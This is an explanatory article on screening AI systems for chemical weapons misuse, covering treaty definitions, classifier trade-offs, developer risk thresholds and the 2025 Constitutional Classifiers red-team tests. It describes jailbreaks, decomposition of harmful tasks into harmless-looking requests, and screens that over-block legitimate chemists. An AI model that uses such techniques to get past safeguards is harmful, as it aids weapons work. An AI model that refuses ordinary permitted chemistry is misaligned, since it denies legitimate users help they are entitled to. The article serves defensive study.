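# Screening AI systems for chemical weapons misuse, including requests split into harmless-looking parts

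## What is screened, and who can see it

Screening for chemical weapons misuse means checking requests to AI systems, the systems' answers, and any purchases or laboratory orders that follow for signs that someone is trying to make a chemical weapon. AI developers, chemistry software vendors, suppliers of chemicals and equipment, operators of laboratories that take orders online, and governments each do part of this work. Most of the chemistry they see is ordinary research, industry or schoolwork, and a harmful project can look the same at a glance. A person may also split one harmful task into requests that each look harmless, a tactic known as decomposition.

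The legal standard is the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it.

### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers chemicals as well as the shells and bombs filled with them. Article II, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in producing a toxic chemical. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

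The permitted purposes fall into four groups: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. The treaty lists only what is allowed and, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, never expressly states what "chemical weapons purposes" are. A chemical that appears on no list is therefore still a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it. Purpose also determines whether tear gas is legal, since police may use it to control a riot but an army that uses it as a method of warfare breaks the treaty.

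Whether the exception applies also depends on quantity. For example, a factory might use 2 tonnes of chemical A a year in a product it sells and keep 1 tonne in stock. If the stock grew to 50 tonnes while sales stayed flat, the substance and stated purpose would be unchanged, but the exception would no longer cover the factory because the amount would not fit that purpose.

The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. Newcomers easily mistake these lists for the ban itself, which is broader. According to NACWC's *Introduction*, a page by India's national authority for the treaty, each state must ensure that toxic chemicals and precursors in general serve only permitted purposes, whereas declaration and verification apply to the scheduled chemicals and to certain facilities.

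Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if it has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon, or if it poses a high risk for another reason, such as a close structural likeness to a chemical already on the list. Schedule 3 also includes chemicals with a weapons history, as NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* records, and others that matter because of what manufacturers can make from them. According to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance 2016* (2016), the order of the three lists roughly follows commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare, with Schedule 1 holding the chemicals that have the least use outside weapons. Some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because their equipment is versatile. Schedule 1 gained four entries in 2020.

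The gap between the criterion and the schedules matters to anyone building a screen. Software can instantly and consistently check a structure against a list, but a match does not prove that a chemical is meant as a weapon, and the lack of a match does not rule it out. A laboratory working on protection against nerve agents, for example, may have a lawful reason to handle a scheduled chemical. AI developers set their own risk thresholds on top of the treaty, and export authorities keep separate control lists, but neither makes a holder's purpose as easy to check as a substance's identity.

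### The AI systems and the parts of a chemist's work

A chemist who wants a new compound decides what it should do, finds candidate molecules, estimates their properties, plans how to make the best one, and then tries the plan in the lab, where it often needs changes. Different AI systems help with different steps. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, surveys many of these systems.

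Molecule generators are used near the start of the process to propose structures that might have the properties a user specifies. Toxicity predictors are used at the next stage to estimate how harmful a structure would be, without anyone having to make the substance. The OPCW group cited one such method that averaged 87% balanced accuracy across nine toxicity tests and 190,000 chemicals, compared with 81% reproducibility for the animal tests themselves. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals and the share of non-toxic chemicals that a method classifies correctly.) These averages over standard hazard tests do not show how well a prediction holds for a molecule unlike any in the training data.

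Retrosynthesis tools help plan syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials, using reaction rules learned from experimental records. Other programs predict whether a proposed reaction will succeed.

Chat models are general-purpose large language models, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions in ordinary language. A chemist can use one at any stage, from reading the literature to working out why an experiment failed. Speakers at a Shanghai meeting in June 2025 described language models that help predict and analyse reactions and synthesis pathways, according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). An agent is a model that can use other software and work through many steps towards a goal. The OPCW group described agents that coordinate design, evaluation and optimisation,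 and that pursue a broad objective over long periods with little guidance.

These differences affect the information available for screening. People tell a chat model why they are asking, what they have tried and what went wrong. A toxicity predictor receives a chemical structure and returns a number, with no record of why the user wants it. An agent may turn one instruction from a person into dozens of calls to specialised tools, and the vendor of such a tool may see the calls but not the instruction.

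### The 2022 molecule-generation study

Much of the present concern goes back to *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, a short paper by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They set a commercial drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules. According to the OPCW group, the model generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical warfare agents.

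The result is an example of dual use, meaning that something has both legitimate and weapons uses. Drug developers need software that recognises toxicity so that they can avoid toxic compounds, but someone looking for such compounds can use the same knowledge. The OPCW group drew this conclusion and added that, in some configurations, such models could reduce the expertise a person needs to explore hazardous chemistry.

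It is unclear how much further the lesson goes. The output was a set of structures with computer-assigned scores. It did not show that anyone could make the molecules, that they would be as toxic in a body as the model estimated, that they would survive storage, or that anyone could deliver a harmful dose to a victim. The toxicity predictions are also least certain for the most novel structures, because the model has the fewest comparable chemicals to learn from. Nor is a long list of candidates evidence that a shortage of them ever held back a would-be attacker. The study is good evidence that a vendor should think about what others could do with its software, but weak evidence about how much closer that software brings anyone to a weapon.

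### The OPCW working group's assessment

The OPCW's Director-General set up the working group to examine what AI means for the treaty, and it ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, by Peter Hotchkiss, the Scientific Advisory Board's secretary, and Hajar Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, lists fifteen members, three from the board and twelve from outside it. The group heard 26 presentations and covered six technical areas, from synthesis prediction to the training of inspectors. Its terms of reference also included the question of which red flags might reveal misuse of AI. It published its report, with sixteen recommendations, in March 2026.

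The OPCW group began its discussion of risk with the past obstacles to making a highly toxic chemical. A maker has needed tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained through practice in troubleshooting, optimising and scaling up, as well as precursors, specialised equipment and a supply chain. Planning tools now do some of the intellectual work, and the group concluded that they can lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis and cut the time it takes. That conclusion covers only planning, and software that proposes a route does not supply the materials for it.

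The OPCW group gave particular attention to automated laboratories. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments customers order over the internet, so the person who designs an experiment need not do any of the hands-on work. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. The group found such systems mostly in advanced research settings but expected them to spread. It warned that less reliance on human expertise could change the signs by which inspectors and police have recognised weapons work. According to one review the group cited, the safety and security concerns are manageable as long as operators act early, keep humans accountable and take cybersecurity seriously.

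The group based its assessment on published literature, expert talks and its members' own experience. It discusses misuse mostly in conditional terms, and part of its support for the claim that automation may "deskill" complex tasks comes from the neighbouring fields of chemical engineering and synthetic biology. Measuring uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it, requires a different kind of study, in which people attempt tasks with and without the model. The report is therefore best read as a well-informed judgement about the direction of change. The OPCW is blunter in its summary of the Shanghai workshop, where it writes that easier access to emerging technologies "has lowered the threshold of the dual use of chemicals". That sentence reports a theme of the presentations, and no measurement accompanies it.

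The group also proposed using AI to support the treaty, with software that would process states' declarations, spot inconsistencies in them and identify unknown substances from instrument readings. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and much of what the group recommended on misuse involves persuasion and preparation, such as keeping a current list of vendors that offer synthesis-planning tools, raising the risks to the treaty with them, and working with states on a list of misuse indicators.

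### Where misuse becomes visible

The OPCW group expected more signs of misuse to appear in people's use of software, and fewer in physical activity alone. It warned that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture once a customer can combine an AI planning tool with a remote laboratory. Someone other than the user may be able to notice signs of misuse at five points.

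| Point | Who can see it | What shows there | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The developer or vendor that runs the system | The question or molecule, and any reason the user gives | Whether the reason is true; what the user owns or has asked elsewhere |
| The answer | The same developer or vendor | The information that actually reaches the user | Whether the user can act on it, or does |
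| The account's history | The same developer or vendor, if it keeps records | Repetition, escalation, and topics that fit together | Other accounts, other companies' systems, offline work |
| The purchase | The supplier; a government, where a licence or report is due | Substance, amount, buyer, destination, stated use | The conversations before it; orders from other suppliers |
| The experiment | The laboratory's operator; inspectors, at declared sites | Materials, procedure and results | How the customer arrived at the design; work in other laboratories |

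The general purpose criterion depends on substance, quantity and purpose, which become visible at different points. The substance may be visible at any of the five points. The quantity is rarely visible before the purchase, because someone who asks a chat model a question doesn't have to commit to an amount. Observers can only infer the purpose from a pattern or rely on what the person claims. That claim may be a cover use, a legitimate purpose that someone offers for a request or purchase that serves a prohibited one. A developer therefore has to judge with less information than the treaty's test requires, while a supplier that knows the amount may have only the buyer's word for the purpose.

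Suppose a harmful project needs three things, A, B and C. The person behind it asks a chat model about A, buys B from a supplier and orders work on C from a cloud laboratory. The customer may look ordinary to each company, and none of the companies has made a mistake. The evidence is split across three sets of records, and no single party holds them all. Privacy law and commercial secrecy give the companies good reasons not to pool those records freely.

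The observers listed in the table are not always present, either. The OPCW group described a mixed market of web services, software that companies install on their own premises, and open-source models that anyone can run locally. A vendor that hosts its tool can monitor the requests. When the software runs on the user's own machine, the developer may see nothing, and the first outside party with a chance to notice is whoever sells the chemicals or runs the laboratory. Some hosted services check who their users are, while others check little or nothing.

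Governments see most where the law requires someone to tell them. The UK government describes an OPCW inspection as essentially verifying that a plant's declaration is accurate and that its activities are consistent with the treaty. Such inspections are better suited to overseeing an industry than to finding a small undeclared effort. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists terrorist groups, other criminals and lone individuals, as well as state programmes, among those who might bring chemical weapons back. AI developers and chemical suppliers may deal with such people long before any inspector does.

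### Two numbers for judging a screen

At most of these points, the practical tool is a classifier, a system that labels content as allowed or prohibited. It usually scores each item and flags those above a threshold. Two measures of its performance are recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate cases it flags.

A screen with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still flag mostly legitimate requests. Suppose a developer receives 10,010 chemistry requests, of which 10 are harmful and 10,000 are legitimate. The screen flags 9 of the harmful requests and 200 of the legitimate ones, so its recall is 90% (9 out of 10) and its false-positive rate is 2% (200 out of 10,000). Reviewers who open the 209 flagged requests will find that 200 of them, about 96%, came from people doing nothing wrong. This happens because harmful requests are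 so rare that even a small share of the legitimate ones outnumbers them.

If the developer lowers the threshold to catch the tenth harmful request, it will also flag more legitimate ones. Suppose it now flags 600 legitimate requests. Recall rises to 100%, the false-positive rate rises to 6%, and the reviewers must read 610 requests to find the 10 harmful ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could do and how a flag affects the person flagged. A hospital whose order is held up may lose much more than a student who loses a few minutes over an unanswered question.

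The example also relies on a count of the harmful requests that got through, which developers don't have in practice. Missed requests aren't flagged, so developers have to estimate recall on a test set that someone has already sorted into harmful and legitimate requests. For dual-use chemistry, sorting them requires judging the purpose of each request, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

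## Deciding what a model may not say

Two reviewers are likely to label a request the same way only if they work from the same written rule. A developer's usage policy may contain little more than a one-line ban on chemical weapons work. Reviewers can classify few real exchanges from that line alone, so someone has to expand it into rules that software can apply to every message.

### How a policy becomes a rule

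Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes how it does this for biology in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and little in the method is specific to biology. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow, and experts inside and outside the company comment on it. Staff then use the rules to produce training data, retrain the classifier and check that it still triggers on harmful material. The rules can change quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to spell out benign uses. In the company's own tests, the rewrite led the system to divert about 85% fewer biology requests.

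The rules sort content into bands, from content that no user should get, through dual-use content that a developer may give to some users and withhold from others, to content that anyone may have. As a precaution, Anthropic also blocks some very likely benign content next to the dual-use band. It calls this a safety margin, and users experience it as false positives.

A developer might sort chemistry requests as follows. The table is an illustration, not any company's actual policy.

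| Kind of request | Likely band | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty history | Allowed | Students, journalists and diplomats need it, and a good answer requires no technical detail |
| Medical treatment after exposure | Allowed | A delay can cost a life, and treatment advice adds little to anyone's ability to make the chemical |
| Industrial safety | Mostly allowed | Workers need to know about storage and spills; detailed questions about the most toxic chemicals may depend on the user |
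| Detection | General principles allowed, specialist detail in the middle band | Laboratories and inspectors need the detail, but it could also help someone avoid notice |
| Production help | Prohibited for chemical weapons, allowed for most ordinary chemicals, middle band in between | This is the help that brings a weapon closest, and also the daily business of the chemical industry |

A request's band depends on what the answer would have to include as well as on the subject. A question about a historical attack belongs in the first row unless the answer would have to include how someone made the agent, in which case it belongs in the last row. A rule based only on subject would misclassify one of these two cases.

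A blocked request can still get an answer. When Fable 5's classifier triggers, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological capability. For the middle band, Anthropic offers one model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) for both describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with more permissive safeguards, open directly only to vetted people and organisations. In effect, Anthropic checks who is asking through an application process rather than during the conversation.

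### A list of substances or a judgement of purpose

A list of substances is the easier basis for a rule, because reviewers will agree on how to apply it and the developer can explain the decision to anyone it blocks. But a rule that blocks every mention of a listed chemical also blocks a nurse who asks how to treat exposure to it. Like the treaty's schedules, the rule also misses any chemical that is not listed.

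Judging a request by its purpose comes closer to the test in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the developer must then infer the intentions of someone it cannot see from a few lines of text, which may give a false purpose. A purpose rule also favours people who explain themselves well over those who type a bare technical question, as chemists often do.

Pesticide research shows both problems because it aims to make chemicals that are toxic. A chemist who wants to kill a pest without harming the farmer has to ask how a family of chemicals poisons living things. Some pesticides are chemically related to warfare agents, so a list of chemical families covers a lot of agricultural work, while a list of individual substances omits most of the toxic chemicals the industry handles. Asking users about their purpose helps little, since a developer can't check the answer from the conversation.

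Drug development poses a similar difficulty because researchers look for compounds with strong effects on the body, and a compound with a strong effect at one dose may be lethal at another. Anthropic gives the example of a blood-pressure drug that came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. The company nevertheless puts toxicology and molecular design in Fable 5's dual-use band, and it concedes that the model is therefore not yet usable for professional drug development.

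The hardest case is defensive research, because it requires much the same knowledge as the prohibited purpose. A team working on an antidote or a detector has to know what an agent does and how it behaves, so a list flags nearly everything the team asks. A purpose rule has to rely on signs such as the team's employer, which can fit either purpose. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a biological example from Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Anthropic had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus. It was suspicious partly because researchers who appeared to be civilians would do the work at a military research institute, though one would also expect to find protective research at such institutes.

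Neither basis is good enough alone, so it seems sensible to use each where it is strongest. A list can pick out requests that deserve closer attention. The kind of help requested can then determine the band, since it is visible to both the classifier and a reviewer. Purpose matters most in the middle band, where a developer does better to verify the user than to judge the purpose they state in the chat.

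### The developers' thresholds

A content policy defines what a classifier should block. Developers also publish frameworks that specify when a model is capable enough to need such protection and how strong the protection must be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit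 one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It can do this without having confirmed the CB-1 capabilities. In its summaries of recent models, Anthropic (2026) writes of Mythos 5.1 that nobody can say with full confidence whether any model passes the lower threshold, so the company assumes that this one does. Its case against CB-2 for Opus 5.5 rests largely on expert testers, who found that the model struggled to produce genuinely new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the literature by relying on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

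Both thresholds affect what users see. CB-1 calls for Anthropic's ASL-3 protections: real-time classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual attempts by testers to break the safeguards, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. CB-2 would extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. Anthropic has already done some of this for Opus 5.5, whose expanded safeguards restrict dual-use biology research. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also count as CB-1 models but have only the narrower safeguards.

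METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes the frameworks that other developers had in force in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Stein-Perlman's post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) is more critical and covers the safeguards that four companies had announced by August 2025.

| Developer and threshold | What the model can do | What follows | Place of chemistry |
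|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training make and use known weapons | ASL-3 protections | Joined with biology |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons | At least equal protections over more uses; advice to policymakers | Joined with biology |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help novices create known threats | Robust safeguards before release; security controls during development | Joined with biology |
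| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Mitigation; classifiers and basic security in 2025 | Joined with biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Meta, critical | Uniquely enable a listed catastrophic scenario | A halt to development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Only in the scenarios for known, medium-impact weapons |
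| xAI, numerical limits | Exceed set scores on tests of malicious use | Filters for chemical and biological weapons abuse in 2025 | Named alongside biology |

OpenAI measures its High threshold against a person with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline stops a developer from arguing that its new model adds nothing because last year's models were already dangerous. OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, which requires safeguards while a model is still in development. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human help, a condition that has no chemical equivalent.

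None of the five companies has a separate threshold for chemical weapons, and the higher thresholds tend to cover them less. Meta includes chemical weapons only in the least severe of its three outcomes. Anthropic names them in CB-2, but a footnote limits the threshold to weapons whose consequences would match or exceed those of COVID-19. It is hard to think of a chemical weapon that would, because chemicals don't spread from person to person. In practice, CB-2 is probably a threshold for biological weapons.

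### Whether chemistry gets less attention

Several writers complain that developers measure chemical risk less thoroughly than biological risk. Hersman and Nelson argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) that pandemic viruses are a poor proxy for other weapons, because making and using a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps. They note that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no such detail about chemical attacks.

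The published record largely supports them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists one entry on chemical risks in its table of contents and ten sections of biological results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 follows the same pattern. METR lists biological weapons, but not chemical weapons, among the three most common threats in the companies' frameworks. Two smaller developers, Magic and G42, cover only biology. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI announced "biological and chemical" safeguards for one product but clarified elsewhere that it meant biological ones.

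Other evidence is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic's September misuse report had a category for biological misuse and none for chemical misuse, but the company chose notable and novel cases and may have found no chemical case that qualified. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a blog post by osint4cbrne, presents the OPCW working group's March 2026 report as the treaty body's acknowledgement of the gap, but the commentary the post cites for that reading dates from November 2025, before the report existed.

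The same post lists several tests that do cover chemistry. ChemSafetyBench alone has more than 30,000 prompts about the properties, legality and synthesis of chemicals. These tests measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it, or refuses to discuss it, but they do not measure uplift. osint4cbrne's main objection is instead that no test measures how well a model helps an analyst find a weapons programme in public records. That would be worth knowing, but it concerns AI as a tool for inspectors and has little bearing on what a chatbot should refuse.

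There is a good case for putting biology first. A pathogen can copy itself and spread, so a small release can become a very large disaster, whereas the amount an attacker can make and deliver limits the harm from a chemical. Large purchases of chemicals also pass through suppliers, which gives defenders chances to intervene that they may not have with biology. Expert testers are scarce, and a company that can run only one thorough study has reason to focus it on the weapon that could kill the most people. Hersman and Nelson reply that the lesser threats are more probable and could still kill many. They add that someone who tries out AI for a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one.

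The argument from severity justifies spending more on biology, but not using a biological test to judge a model's chemistry skills. If a model's biology improves first, a joint threshold switches on chemical safeguards early, which hurts only legitimate chemists. If its chemistry improves first, a developer that relies on biological tests may switch them on too late. The danger of acting too late has passed for Anthropic's current models, because the company already assumes that they meet CB-1. Better chemical testing would now be most useful for deciding what the classifiers should cover and checking that they cover it.

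### The nuclear classifier and a chemical equivalent

Anthropic has built one weapons classifier with a government agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that NNSA staff first spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, which it generated from examples supplied by the NNSA. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels. Because the prompts were artificial, the agency didn't have to reveal secrets and Anthropic didn't have to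 reveal its users' conversations.

In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Because all the errors were on harmful prompts, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far larger share than in real traffic. They also imply that the test included few benign prompts. If the set had 400 prompts (an invented figure), about 108 would have been benign, and the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%, which would produce a great many false flags across millions of harmless conversations.

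Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of its real traffic, which produced some false positives. News from the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified them as discussion of current events. The only correct flag that Anthropic describes was of prompts from its own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying messages and did not know the classifier was running.

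A chemical version would first need a partner with the right knowledge. In the United States, the NNSA is an obvious counterpart for nuclear questions, but expertise in chemical weapons is spread across defence laboratories, police forces, industry and the OPCW. The OPCW working group has proposed that states help compile a list of misuse indicators, which could be a starting point. The compilers would have to decide, as the NNSA did, which indicators they can share with a company without revealing dangerous information. Hersman and Nelson want public-private partnerships in which both government and company staff hold security clearances, because governments lack companies' data on suspicious users and companies lack classified intelligence.

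Assembling the harmless examples would be the larger difficulty. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, but chemistry comes up in homework, farming, cleaning, cooking and medicine, and a hundred benign prompts would cover little of that range. Pesticide chemists, toxicologists and defensive researchers would have to contribute examples from their own work and say which flags would get in their way. Developers would also need to report results on ordinary traffic, since they can learn little about the burden on legitimate users from a high score on a mostly harmful test set.

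### Who should write the rules

In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (2026), Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, objects to leaving these decisions to AI companies. He starts from Anthropic's job advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post. In his view, people in these jobs do the work of treaty verification officers, but they answer to a chief executive in a competitive market who can overrule or dismiss them. The OPCW has 193 member states and deep expertise, but it can't make a private company submit its tests for review or consult the OPCW before releasing a model.

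Sofi also points out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards. He wants the law to require companies to submit their weapons-related evaluations to an outside body competent to judge them. California and the EU already require developers to publish risk frameworks, and New York will follow in 2027, but he notes that none of these laws specifically addresses weapons evaluations.

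In their reply, the companies partly agree. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. It therefore separates what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the best way to carry out those recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Sofi quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI, which responds that a company that accepts this reasoning should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

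Companies can also point to their speed and technical knowledge. Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's rules in weeks, and it is hard to imagine 193 governments doing the same. Companies can cite outside testing too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the firm Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release, but does not specify whether anyone tested its chemistry.

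Both sides can cite an episode from August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for eleven months on exchanges with contractors (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company published this itself, in a report that its own policy requires. But the gap in a safeguard it regards as essential lasted almost a year, and under present arrangements the OPCW would have had no way to discover it.

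People in this dispute often treat two jobs as one, though different bodies could do them. Writing detailed rules and revising them every few weeks requires access to the model and its traffic, which the OPCW doesn't have. Checking whether the rules match the purposes the treaty permits, and whether the safeguards were switched on, requires independence more than speed. The treaty's duties already fall on states, so a government that wanted outside checks on AI developers could legislate for them at home, with advice from the OPCW, without waiting for a treaty amendment.

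## Screening a single request and its answer

Software has to apply the screening rules while the user waits, because no developer can have a person read every message. Developers use several layers of protection. They remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, screen the request, screen the answer as the model writes it, and run a slower check on anything an earlier screen flags.

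### Training data and refusals

A language model learns chemistry from its training text, so developers can try to remove dangerous documents before training. They can look for these documents with keyword lists and automated classifiers, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline that combines fixed rules with trained classifiers, built to test whether a model trained without the removed documents would durably lack the knowledge in them. The test used documents related to biological threats, not chemical ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reviews this work and rates careful document filtering as highly effective at suppressing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

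Dangerous passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a data filter that removes whole documents also discards good text. Some studies reviewed in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that a model can be harder to train to refuse questions about a harmful subject if it has seen less of that subject. The Frontier Model Forum says that a model may also assemble a dangerous capability from harmless pieces, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimisation techniques. This is probably a bigger problem for chemistry than for biology, because so much of the knowledge behind a chemical weapon is everyday knowledge in the chemical industry. Correcting a data filter is also slow, because the developer has to retrain the model after changing the filter's rules.

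In refusal training, the developer gives the model examples of requests to decline, or rewards it for declining them. The model then decides whether to answer, with the whole conversation available, at no extra cost per message. This works well for ordinary harmful requests, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gives harmless responses to a high proportion of single harmful requests.

Refusal training works much less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thousands of jailbreaks seeking chemical weapons information, and refusal training alone stopped 14%. They had kept only attempts that succeeded against a version of the model without refusal training, so the test was harder than typical traffic. They also trained the model on successful attacks,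 but what it learned in one setting did not reliably carry over to others.

### Requests, answers and second checks

The remaining layers are separate programs that run alongside the model. A request classifier scores the user's message before the model answers, so it can stop the model from writing anything harmful. Much of the computation it needs is due to the length of the input. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, Sharma and colleagues found that the input averaged about 19,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the answer about 600.

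A request classifier runs before the model has answered, which is a disadvantage with questions whose band depends on the answer, such as those about historical attacks. An answer classifier can examine the text itself. Sharma and colleagues built one that estimates, at every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

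The drawback is that some text reaches the user before the system cuts off the answer. In a test on 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the complete system blocked 96.7%. The researchers found harmful information in what a user would have seen before the cutoff in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

A slower check can use a larger model, more context or a human reader, because it handles only what an earlier screen has flagged. Some developers run it before they refuse, so that users aren't refused because of a false alarm. Others run it afterwards to decide what to do about an account, as with the system that summarised conversations flagged by Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

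### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers method builds the request and answer screens from a constitution, which has a harmful list and a harmless list. For their chemical weapons version, Sharma and colleagues took chemicals from the treaty's schedules and prohibited particular kinds of help with them, such as acquisition, production and delivery. The harmless list covers ordinary chemistry, including cooking, cleaning products, water treatment and school experiments. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as writing a computer virus, so that the classifier learns to leave those to other safeguards.

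The researchers then turn the lists into training examples. A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests for every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals, since a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier that refusals are harmful. Software translates and rewords the examples, which helps the classifier learn meanings rather than particular phrases. Finally, the researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless exchanges collected from contractors, not users.

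Including examples from the harmless list improved the classifier's robustness to attacks by more than 40%. These examples help because developers first decide how many legitimate requests they are willing to block, then set the threshold as low as that limit allows. A classifier that confuses household chemistry with weapons work needs a high threshold to stay within the limit, which lets harmful requests through.

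### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested the method in two ways. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten CBRN questions. About 183 people actively took part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. A language model graded each answer against a list of points an unguarded model would have included.

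None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. Across all their reports, the most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six. The grader did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from information someone could act on, so some of those answers may have scored too high. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate too high for any company to offer it to customers.

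For the second test, the team built the chemical weapons version with smaller classifiers, a longer harmless list and new thresholds. It blocked more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But this version faced only automated attacks, and the version that people attacked was too impractical to use, so neither test shows how a practical chemical screen holds up against determined people.

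Chemists also face a higher false-positive rate than the average user. In 1,000 chemistry conversations that Sharma and colleagues took from a public collection of chats, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals in general traffic. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from a widely used test of general knowledge and 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

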